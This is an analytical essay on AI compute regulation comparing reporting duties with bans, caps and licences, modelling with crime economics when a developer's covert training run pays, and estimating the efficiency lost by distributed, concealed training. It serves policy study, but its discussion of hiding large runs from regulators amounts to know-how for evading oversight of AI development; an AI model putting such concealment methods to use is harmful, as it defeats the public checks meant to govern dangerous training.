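# When evading AI compute rules is rational: reporting duties compared with bans, caps and licences

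## What is the difference between having to report a training run and being forbidden to do it?

Several governments have written rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, based on how much computation was used to train them. The best-known of these rules let a developer build a model of any size as long as it tells the authorities. Other rules, which exist mainly as proposals, would forbid models above a certain size or require official permission first. A developer could try to evade any of these rules by training its model in secret. Secrecy makes training slower and more expensive and tends to produce a worse model, so a developer would need a good reason to attempt it. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether the law requires a report or forbids the training run.

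### Training compute and why rules measure it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it data while a computer gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs improve. The whole process is called a training run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that the computer performs during the run. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of that.

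The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times the speed of each times how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 10,000 A100s a year. Newer chips are much faster, and no real run keeps its chips at full speed, but a run of this size still takes a great deal of hardware. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost at about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, excluding salaries and the experiments that come before the final run.

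This dependence on hardware attracted regulators. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset without leaving a trace, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four useful properties of compute: outsiders can detect large concentrations of it, suppliers can deny it to particular users, it can be measured in numbers, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Researchers routinely count chips already. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, estimated that Broadcom, a chip company, had shipped about 800,000 AI chips called TPUs in one quarter. Epoch AI also converts such totals into H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit, and got 2 million for the quarter.

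Electricity use also reveals large runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Historically, all of that power went to one site. Some developers now make each site less conspicuous through distributed training, in which chips at several distant sites train one model together. But Kryś and colleagues stress that training at the frontier still takes vast numbers of chips.

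Developers also know in advance how much compute a training run will use. According to the European Union's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, large-scale training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer that breaks a compute rule has therefore probably done so deliberately.

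### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this is as capable as the most advanced models, and classes it as posing "systemic risk".

Rules use training compute as a proxy for risk because more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These links are loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy. They would use a threshold only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for a closer look, then choose precautions based on tests of the model itself. They add that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so that fewer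 developers face them.

The number of models above a compute threshold changes quickly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none known to exceed 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains why a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold gradually applies to smaller firms. If legislators raise it to exempt those firms, developers' growing efficiency lets them train strong models with less compute than the new threshold.

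Recent evidence supports the second half of that argument. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had trained most of its 2026 releases, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. The largest may have used more. Anthropic once supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has argued for 10^25, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

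Thresholds also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them relied on developers' own compute figures. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported runs.

### From a notice to a ban

As Hyperdimensional points out, a threshold implies nothing about the content of the rule attached to it. Crossing 10^26 FLOP might oblige a developer to fill in a form, or it might be a crime. In rising order of severity, the main possibilities are these:

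- Report the run. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to notify the government of runs above 10^26 FLOP. In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission's AI Office without delay.
- Publish safety plans and report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires this of large developers.
- Submit to audit. A proposal from Anthropic, which Radar Digital summarised in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), would give independent evaluators access to laboratories' internal processes. An audit law would make such access compulsory.
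- Obtain a licence. The familiar model is medicine, where a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. An AI licence would put the same condition on starting a large run.
- Stay under a cap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal for an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would limit a run to about $700,000 of computing.
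- Stop altogether. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would pause advanced AI development.

The main divide in this list is between the audit and the licence. A developer that has to report, publish or undergo an audit may still go ahead with its run, and these duties together make up a reporting regime. Under licensing, the developer may not go ahead until an authority approves the run. A cap or a moratorium prohibits runs that the developer cannot make lawful by applying for permission.

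A reporting regime can give the government power to intervene without becoming a licensing regime. CNA, in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), reported on a draft that would let the US government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of grave harm, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Under that draft, release and use would be allowed by default, and the government would have to justify blocking them.

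### Compliance, avoidance, defiance and evasion

Suppose an invented company, Tarn, wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a country where the law only requires companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Tarn has four options.

Tarn can comply by filing the report and training the model. It can avoid the rule by lawfully arranging its work so that the rule does not apply. For example, if its engineers find a way to get a good enough model from 9 × 10^25 FLOP, Tarn does not have to report the run. It can defy the law openly by training the full-sized model and refusing to file, perhaps because its lawyers think the law is invalid and want a court to rule on it. Or it can evade the law by training the full-sized model, filing nothing and hiding the run. Only evasion involves a covert run, meaning one hidden from the authority that the rule entitles to know about it or stop it.

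The line between avoidance and evasion is unclear in practice. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In one of their examples, seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. They expect AI firms to behave similarly, because the cost of complying discourages full compliance while heavy penalties deter outright violations.

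Compute thresholds leave room for lawful avoidance. Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the US order nor the EU Act counted the compute used to run a finished model, even though more of it can make up for less training. Ansari (2026) found the same gap in every regime surveyed in *Beyond Training*. Heim and Koessler are less worried about circumvention, because a developer that simply cuts its training compute, with the same methods as before, ends up with a weaker model. Avoidance can therefore be possible and still mean giving up some capability. The size of that loss also affects the incentive to evade, since Tarn has little reason to risk a covert run if it can get most of what it wants lawfully.

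Now suppose the law changes and 10^26 FLOP becomes a cap. Tarn's smaller run was a way around the reporting duty, but it is plain compliance with a cap, which is meant to keep runs small. Open defiance is also less likely to work. A company that refuses to file a report may face a fine and still keep its model, but one that openly starts a forbidden run gives the authorities a chance to stop the run before it finishes. If a developer is determined to have the forbidden model, hiding the run may be its only chance of success.

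### What there is to gain

Under the reporting law, Tarn can train the same model whether or not it reports the run. Evasion can spare it only the burden of reporting: the paperwork, the exposure of any business secrets in the report, and whatever extra scrutiny follows. But secrecy makes the entire run more expensive. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for Tarn's model would cost about $210 million. If hiding the run raised that bill by only a tenth, reporting would have to cost Tarn more than $21 million for evasion to be worthwhile, even without counting the risk of getting caught.

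Under a ban, Tarn can't have the model if it obeys the law, so evasion gains it the whole run and everything the finished model might earn. Secrecy is as burdensome as before, but Tarn now weighs that burden against the value of a frontier model rather than the nuisance of filing a report. It might accept a burden that would be absurd to take on just to avoid paperwork, because no law-abiding competitor can offer the same product.

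Evading a cap gains a developer less than the whole run, because it could lawfully train the best model that fits under the cap. The gain is only the difference between that model and the one it would train by evading. If models below 10^26 FLOP can reach the frontier, as Anthropic's figures suggest, a cap at that level may leave a good lawful alternative, while a cap at 10^24 FLOP would leave a much poorer one. Under licensing, the gain depends on whether the developer expects approval. If it does, evasion saves only the trouble of applying, but if it expects a refusal, it is in the same position as under a ban.

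The distinction helps make sense of a disagreement about whether regulation leads to secrecy. Hyperdimensional warns that governments that try to control AI may end up "driving much of AI development into the dark", and compares the likely result to the war on drugs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulation, together with the difficulty of getting enough chips, would discourage secret runs. Both claims are about regulation in general, but each could be right about a different kind of rule.

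All of this assumes that developers are rational in a narrow sense. Evasion is rational for a developer if, in its own judgement, the likely gains outweigh the drawbacks and the chance of discovery. Much regulation rests on the same assumption. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of how to design such rules, notes that its mechanisms work through the outcomes providers expect, rather than by physically stopping anyone from deploying a model. It describes this as "implicitly assuming rational behaviour by providers".

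Evasion can be rational in this sense without being justified. A covert run might be very profitable and still expose millions of people to a danger they never accepted, because the developer counts harm to others only if it cares about that harm or the law makes it pay for it. Companies also won't always do what is rational in this sense. Plenty would obey a law they could profitably break, out of conscience or because their staff would refuse to take part, and others might break one at a loss because they had overestimated their chances of staying hidden.

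## How would a developer work out whether evasion pays?

Most of the method for putting Tarn's choice into numbers comes from the economics of crime. Since the 1960s, economists have treated breaking a law as a gamble in which the offender weighs the likely gain against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. A developer considering a covert training run would also have to count the cost of keeping it secret.

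### Crime as a gamble

The method comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. On this view, criminals need not have unusual motives. They just face different benefits and costs from everyone else. Becker wrote the value of an offence as

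p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U (for "utility") is how much the offender values a given sum. A convicted offender ends up with Y − f and a lucky one with Y, and the formula averages the two according to their likelihood. For an offender that cares only about the average amount of money, it shrinks to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected penalty.

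*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this calculation to an Indian company that must protect personal data. Complying costs the company 100 million rupees a year. Neglecting the duty saves that money but exposes the company to 3.5 billion rupees in fines and lost reputation. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator catches and punishes it, the expected loss is 525 million rupees, so the company should comply. The same is true at any probability above 2.9%. Because the penalties are already so much larger than the cost of complying, the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

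That company breaks the law by failing to act, which costs it nothing, but many other offences take money or time. Becker later pointed out that thieves spend money on weapons and time on planning, and that a rational thief would spend up to the value of the loot. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, considered offenders who also spend money to reduce their chance of getting caught.

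This extension changed one of Becker's conclusions. Becker had reasoned that, if offenders were indifferent to risk, the state could save money by catching very few and fining them enormously, because catching people costs a lot and fining them costs very little. Malik found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can pay to avoid it. Curry and Mongrain (2004) explain in *What You Don’t See Can’t Hurt You* that this is because a higher penalty gives offenders more incentive to hide, and society normally gets nothing from the money they spend on hiding.

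Curry and Mongrain studied laws on drugs, gambling and prostitution, but the legal limit in their analysis has the same structure as a compute cap. A person may consume up to the limit. Someone who exceeds it gets the benefit of the extra consumption, minus the expected penalty and whatever they spend on hiding it. People who stay within the limit spend nothing on hiding because they have nothing to hide.

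### The calculation under a reporting law

If a training run would cost K when done openly and as efficiently as possible, a covert run of the same quality costs s times K, where s is the stealth multiplier. The multiplier covers both spending on concealment and the efficiency lost by working in secret. It can't be less than 1, because K is already the lowest cost of doing the job. Its actual size has to be estimated from evidence, but a developer can start the calculation before knowing it.

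Let V be the value of the finished model to the developer before subtracting the cost of training. If the developer complies with a reporting law, it gets the model, pays for the training and bears the compliance cost, c:

V − K − c

If it evades, it gets a covertly trained model worth Vs, pays the higher training cost, and runs a risk p of discovery and a penalty F:

Vs − sK − pF

Suppose for now that the covert model is as good as the open one, so that Vs equals V. Evasion then pays if

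V − sK − pF > V − K − c

V appears on both sides and cancels out. Moving the remaining terms around gives sK < K + c − pF, and dividing by K gives the condition

s < s*, where s* = 1 + (c − pF)/K

The break-even multiplier, s*, is the largest stealth multiplier at which evasion still pays. Evasion pays only if secrecy costs no more than the developer saves by not reporting, minus the expected penalty. If the expected penalty is larger than the compliance cost, s* is below 1, and evasion would lose money even if secrecy were free.

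This result is the same however much the developer expects to earn from the model.

Two of the assumptions so far favour the evader. The first is that secrecy doesn't make the model worse. If it does, so that Vs is less than V, the developer has to subtract the difference from what it saves. The second is that a developer who is caught keeps the model and pays only the penalty. That seems reasonable for a run that was lawful apart from the missing report, but evasion would be even less attractive if the law let the authorities confiscate unreported models.

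### The calculation under a ban

Under a ban, a developer that complies gets only V0, the net value of its best lawful fallback, such as training a smaller model or entering a different line of business.

A developer that evades pays sK whatever happens. If nobody discovers the run, it keeps a model worth Vs. If the authorities do discover the run, they stop it or take the model away, and the developer pays the penalty as well. On average, evasion is therefore worth

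(1 − p)Vs − sK − pF

Evasion pays if this is more than V0, which gives

s < s*, where s* = ((1 − p)Vs − V0 − pF)/K

The model's value no longer cancels out, so a developer can justify spending more to hide a more valuable model. But an evader who is caught can lose the model as well as pay the fine, so it stands to lose far more from discovery than it did under the reporting law.

### A worked example

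The figures here are illustrative, and amounts of money are in millions of dollars. Open training costs 100, the model is worth 1,000 however the developer trains it, and the lawful fallback is worth 200. The chance of discovery is 0.3. Under the reporting law, compliance costs 2 and the penalty for evasion is 1. Under the ban, the penalty is 500.

Under reporting, s* = 1 + (2 − 0.3 × 1)/100, or about 1.02.

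Under the ban, s* = (0.7 × 1,000 − 200 − 0.3 × 500)/100 = 3.5.

Now suppose that secrecy triples the cost of training. A developer that evades the reporting law ends up with about 700 on average, compared with 898 if it files the report. A developer that evades the ban ends up with 250 on average, compared with 200 if it obeys. The same increase in cost therefore deters the first developer but not the second, even though the second faces a penalty 500 times as large.

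The result for reporting would hold even if the figures were far off. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the EU's AI Act may add as much as 17% to the development costs of affected projects. That estimate covers far more than filing a report, but even setting c to 17 would raise s* only to about 1.17. A developer would accept a threefold training cost just to avoid reporting only if compliance cost more than 200, which is twice the cost of the training.

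The result for the ban is much less secure. Changing any one of the four main quantities can reverse it:

| Change to the ban example | New s* | Point at which s* falls to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Lawful fallback rises from 200 to 300 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Penalty rises from 500 to 700 | 2.9 | 667 |
| Covert model's value falls from 1,000 to 500 | 0 | 929 |

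The last column shows how small a drop in the covert model's value would wipe out the gain from evasion. At a multiplier of 3, evasion beats compliance by only 50, so the gain disappears if the covert model is worth 7% less than the open one. If it were worth half as much, the developer would gain nothing by evading even if the covert run were free.

The cost of training openly also matters. The developer in the example can afford to spend up to 350 on covert training, which is 3.5 times an open cost of 100 but seven times an open cost of 50. A ban that relies only on covert training being inefficient is therefore hardest to enforce when the forbidden model would cost little to train relative to what it would earn.

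Raising the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers s* by as much as doubling the fine to 1,000 would. Becker showed that an offender who is indifferent to risk responds equally to a given percentage change whether it applies to the probability of punishment or to its size. But the punishment has to include everything the offender loses. A developer who is caught here loses a model worth 1,000 as well as the fine of 500, so the fine is only a third of the loss. A 10% increase in the chance of discovery therefore costs the evader 45 on average, while a 10% increase in the fine costs it 15.

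### How penalties affect hiding

A developer could probably lower its chance of discovery by spending more on secrecy, and a ban gives it much more reason to do so than a reporting law. In the example, lowering that chance by one percentage point saves the evader of a ban $15 million on average, and the evader of the reporting law $10,000. Curry and Mongrain's condition for the best amount of hiding is that the last dollar spent on it saves exactly one dollar of expected penalty, so a developer evading a ban would hide much more thoroughly. The fixed 0.3 in the example therefore has to be the chance of discovery that remains after the developer has paid for its secrecy.

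Raising the fine from 500 to 700 strengthens this incentive, making each percentage point worth $17 million. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes the general pattern, in which a heavier penalty discourages some people from breaking the law and leads the rest to put more effort into covering up. Sanchirico regards that effort as pure waste, because companies could have used the same resources to make something.

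Some economists go further and argue that tougher enforcement can increase crime. Nussim and Tabbach (2009) found in *Deterrence and avoidance* that this can happen when offenders can take steps to reduce their expected punishment. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) reached a similar result in *Crime and punishment* for cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to charge high prices. If the firms can spend money on avoiding detection, tougher penalties may lead them to overcharge by more.

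A developer that would obey the law under a lower fine would also obey it under a higher one, because the higher fine makes evasion worth less however much the developer spends on hiding. But a heavy fine could lead a developer that has already decided to break the law to break it by more. If the fine induces it to buy very good concealment, it may then see little extra risk in exceeding a compute cap by a factor of ten instead of two.

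Sanchirico prefers to make concealment harder. He would design investigations to exploit the limits of people's memory and reasoning, and how easily agreements among conspirators to keep quiet break down. In the developer's calculation, that would raise the stealth multiplier or the chance of discovery instead of relying on the fine.

### When the penalty comes late

Companies rarely leave behind enough documents for outsiders to reconstruct such a calculation, but DuPont did. The American chemical company released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, for more than six decades. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents that emerged in court to reconstruct a decision from 1984, when the company learned that PFOA had entered local water supplies. Its executives could stop using the chemical, keep using it and pay to reduce the pollution,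 or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales calculated that this could have been the most profitable choice even if the executives had foreseen a billion-dollar penalty, as long as they put the chance of paying it below 19%. The researchers could not establish what probability the executives had in mind, so the case leaves open whether anyone at DuPont made such a calculation.

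Delay was one reason pollution made financial sense for DuPont, which began paying significant penalties 33 years after the decision. A penalty due that far in the future costs a company much less in today's money, because it can invest the money in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales estimate that $1 billion in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, a discount of about 7% a year.

In the ban example, the same discount would reduce a fine of 500 paid ten years after the run to about 250 in today's money, raising s* from 3.5 to about 4.25. If the authorities also took ten years to discover the run, the model might have earned its full value by then, leaving nothing to confiscate. In that case s* would be about 7.25. A 30% chance of discovery therefore seriously threatens a developer only if discovery comes while the model is still valuable.

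### Risk and the limits of fines

The condition for the ban compares averages, but a developer gets only one outcome. At a stealth multiplier of 3, the evader in the example has a 70% chance of making 700 and a 30% chance of losing 800. Its average gain is 250, but many companies would prefer a certain 200. A cautious developer may therefore obey a ban even when evasion would pay on average.

Other developers may find evasion more attractive than its average payoff suggests. Becker observed that offenders usually seem to respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, and two studies he cites found the same pattern for seven serious crimes in the United States. In his theory, this pattern implies that offenders enjoy risk, or at least accept it without full compensation. Those crime figures don't show that AI companies have the same tastes. But even without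 a taste for risk, a company that expects to go bankrupt without a breakthrough might gamble because it has little left to lose.

The same company might be unable to pay the fine. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes, 1998), a survey of how governments enforce environmental rules, lists limits on penalties among the problems regulators face. In the example, raising the fine to 700 was just enough to deter evasion at a multiplier of 3. If the developer had only 300 left to seize, that fine would work as a fine of 300, the break-even multiplier would rise to 4.1, and evasion would pay again. This is especially likely with a small developer that has put most of its money into the covert run. Once a fine exceeds what the company owns, increasing it adds no deterrence, and the authorities have to rely on other penalties or on finding the run sooner.

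### Managers and staff

The calculation treats a developer as a single decision-maker, but in a real company the people who decide on a covert run may not be the ones who bear the consequences. According to Shapira and Zingales, by the time the news about PFOA came out, the DuPont executives of the 1980s had died, retired or kept their reputations intact. A manager in that position can benefit from the success of an illegal project and leave the penalty to a successor.

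This kind of conflict between managers and owners doesn't seem necessary to explain what DuPont did. An earlier summary of the same research, *Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), concluded that a manager working purely for the shareholders would also have chosen to pollute. In other companies, a manager may take more risk than the shareholders want if delivering the model could bring a promotion, or less if evasion could lead to prison.

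Staff have their own reasons to obey the law. Arlen (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, draws on psychological evidence that people care about others and make most decisions by intuition, in ways that depend heavily on the organisation around them. Arlen still concludes that the law can deter misconduct in organisations only if companies are liable for all their employees' misconduct and face sanctions that remove the expected profit. Otherwise a company has little reason to build a workplace where employees obey the law.

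Even a few scrupulous employees could change the calculation, because a covert run stays secret only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet. Suppose 50 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting the run. The chance that at least one of them will report it is just under 40%. In the example, a 40% chance of discovery lowered s* to 2.0, which made evasion unprofitable at a multiplier of 3.

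But large groups sometimes break the law together. Sanchirico mentions the accounting scandal at HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, in which 17 employees pleaded guilty. Colleagues also influence one another, so their decisions to speak up or stay silent are probably not independent. The true chance of a report could therefore be well above or below 40%.

### People who obey when evasion would pay

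A more basic objection is that many people obey laws they could profitably break. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, studied a local church tax in Germany that members are legally required to pay. The church could check payments against official tax records but never did, so on a purely financial calculation nobody should have paid anything.

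*The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL, reports that 21% of taxpayers still paid what they owed or more. The researchers then sent different letters to groups drawn from 35,603 church members. Letters that mentioned possible enforcement reduced evasion, almost entirely among people who had evaded the tax before. Dwenger and colleagues found no sign that the threat of enforcement weakened other people's sense of duty.

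The experiment therefore partly supports Becker's theory. A substantial minority paid out of something like duty, but 79% paid less than they owed, and most of those paid nothing. The sums were also small, at no more than 100 euros a year, so people who paid might not have done so if they had owed much more.

Evidence about companies is more relevant to AI developers. In their study of paper mills, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe a long-standing puzzle in environmental regulation, which is that most firms seem to comply even though penalties are limited. Some researchers attribute this to social norms and corporate culture. Others look for economic explanations. In Harrington's 1988 theory, for example, the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm may obey even when the immediate fine is small, because a violation would bring harsher treatment in later years.

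Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, doubt that compliance under weak enforcement is much of a puzzle. In Norway, the authorities inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they found, yet serious violations were fairly rare. When Nyborg and Telle separated minor violations from serious ones in the enforcement records, the pattern matched the standard theory quite well. The authorities were lax about minor violations, which were common, but firms that committed serious ones faced a credible threat of harsh punishment.

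Becker's theory also allows for a sense of duty. His list of influences on crime includes a person's willingness to break the law, which he thought education might reduce, and he counted psychological rewards as part of an offender's income. In the example of the ban, a developer at a multiplier of 3 would obey if its reluctance to break the law were worth more than 50 to it. But an economist who can add any amount of reluctance after the fact can explain any behaviour. To be useful, an estimate of reluctance has to be made before the decision, and nobody has measured how much profit an AI developer would give up to obey a ban.

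High average compliance would also be less reassuring here than in taxation. A tax office can still collect most of its revenue if one company in twenty cheats. But a single developer with an unusually valuable project, a poor lawful alternative and few scruples could defeat a ban meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

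## How much efficiency does secrecy cost?

Nobody has published figures from a covert run, so any estimate of the stealth multiplier, s, must rely on indirect evidence. We have good evidence about one likely source of inefficiency, distributed training. Companies and volunteer groups have used it openly, either because one site lacked enough electricity or to pool hardware with different owners, and their published results show how much performance they lost. A developer that couldn't risk using one conspicuous data centre would probably face similar losses, even before it spent anything on hiding.

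### Why training favours one large site

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers divide the work among thousands. In the standard method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. All the groups must wait for the slowest to finish before they can pool their results, make the same change to every copy and start the next step.

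This requires very fast connections. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes of data per second, and machines in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes per second. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits per second is roughly a thousand times slower than the connection between machines in a data centre.

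Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take using the standard method over home broadband. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange of results would take about eight days. The run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

A single site also makes breakdowns easier to handle. Avraham and colleagues cite the run in which Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Because all the chips work in step, one faulty chip can stall the whole run. A company that owns the entire cluster can keep spare machines ready and restart from a recent saved copy.

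### How distance reduces efficiency

Much of the recent work on long-distance training builds on DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from 2023. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their copies since the last shared version, use the result to update that version, and continue training from there. If they do this every 500 steps instead of every step, they need 500 times less communication.

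The drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges because each one learns from different data. Averaging their separate improvements usually gives a worse result than computing a single improvement across all the sites. The problem gets worse as the number of copies increases.

Developers can reduce communication further by compressing the updates, sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits. This loses information, so each site commonly records what it left out and adds it to later updates, and most of the information eventually arrives.

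Small sites also limit the size of the model. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site has to hold the entire model in memory, so a developer with many small sites might have plenty of computing power and still be unable to train a large model. It could train a small model on much more data, but beyond a certain point a larger model would learn more from the same number of operations. It could also split the model across sites. Each site would then need less memory, but the sites would have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

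### What the experiments found

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of drift. The researchers trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, using either standard training or DiLoCo with up to eight copies. Both methods used the same amount of data at each model size, and the researchers compared the models' prediction errors on text kept out of training.

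With eight copies, DiLoCo's error was 3.9% higher than standard training's for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did slightly better than standard training and four did 0.29% worse. Drift therefore seems to matter less as models grow. The study did not test eight copies above 2.4 billion parameters, and it calculated the delays that slow links would cause instead of measuring them.

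Google has since developed a version in which the sites don't wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided the chips into eight groups and matched the quality of standard training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. The eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training, because a fault stopped only the group in which it occurred.

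Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives the standard method only 27%, but that figure is for a weaker version that can't continue on the remaining chips when some fail. The announcement also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. In Google's benchmark comparison, models trained with the new method scored 64.1% on average, against 64.4% for conventional training.

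If dividing the chips into groups makes training cheaper, as these results might suggest, law-abiding developers can do it too, which lowers K, the cost of open training, for everyone. The experiments show that training across a few large, well-connected sites loses very little efficiency compared with training at one, but they don't show this for hundreds of small sites.

Two other projects trained models over the ordinary internet with participants who could come and go. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. At most 20 participants contributed to each update. They worked separately for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging compressed results, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

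The finished model, Covenant-72B, was broadly level with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained conventionally. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. It reached this level with only about half as many training tokens, more likely because data and training methods had improved since LLaMA-2's release in 2023 than because distance made training more efficient. Those improvements probably made up for any efficiency lost to distance. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for such differences.

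Avraham and colleagues compared their system more directly with a conventional one. Over 40 days, they trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. They split the model into seven parts so that no machine had to hold all of it. For each unit of available computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a conventional cluster, and the model's quality came close to that of a centrally trained version.

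Part of that loss came from relying on volunteers, who joined the run 669 times and left 607 times. Similarly, an average of 24.4 participants were submitting work to Covenant-72B at any time, but the system used the contributions of only 16.9, partly to guard against poor or dishonest work. A covert developer that owned all its hardware could avoid most of this waste.

### How far these runs are from the frontier

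A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the proposed international cap of 10^24 FLOP and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times as large.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest completed internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that developers will gather enough chips for that this decade.

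Past projects give some idea of how many chips such a network could attract. Volunteers lent their computers to Folding@home to simulate proteins, and at its peak the project had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

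The gap in size is weak evidence about what a rich developer could do. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible and attributes the gap mainly to a lack of hardware. The companies that could afford the hardware have little reason to try, because they can build data centres, which are more efficient, so nobody has tested these methods at the scale where a compute cap would matter most.

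### Estimating the multiplier

We can compare these experiments by converting each loss into extra compute. Based on Charles and colleagues' fitted trend for standard training, doubling the compute lowers a model's prediction error by only about 3%, so undoing even a small rise in error can take a lot of compute. The 1.1% penalty for eight copies corresponds to about a third of a doubling, or 26% more compute. For the smallest model, the 3.9% penalty corresponds to more than twice as much compute.

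| Experiment | What the figure covers | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, 4 copies, 10 billion parameters | Drift between copies | 1.06 |
| Charles and colleagues, 8 copies, 2.4 billion parameters | Drift between copies | 1.26 |
| Lidin and colleagues, up to 20 participants | Time spent waiting for data | 1.06 |
| Avraham and colleagues, 330 machines | Slow links, breakdowns and turnover | 1.6 |

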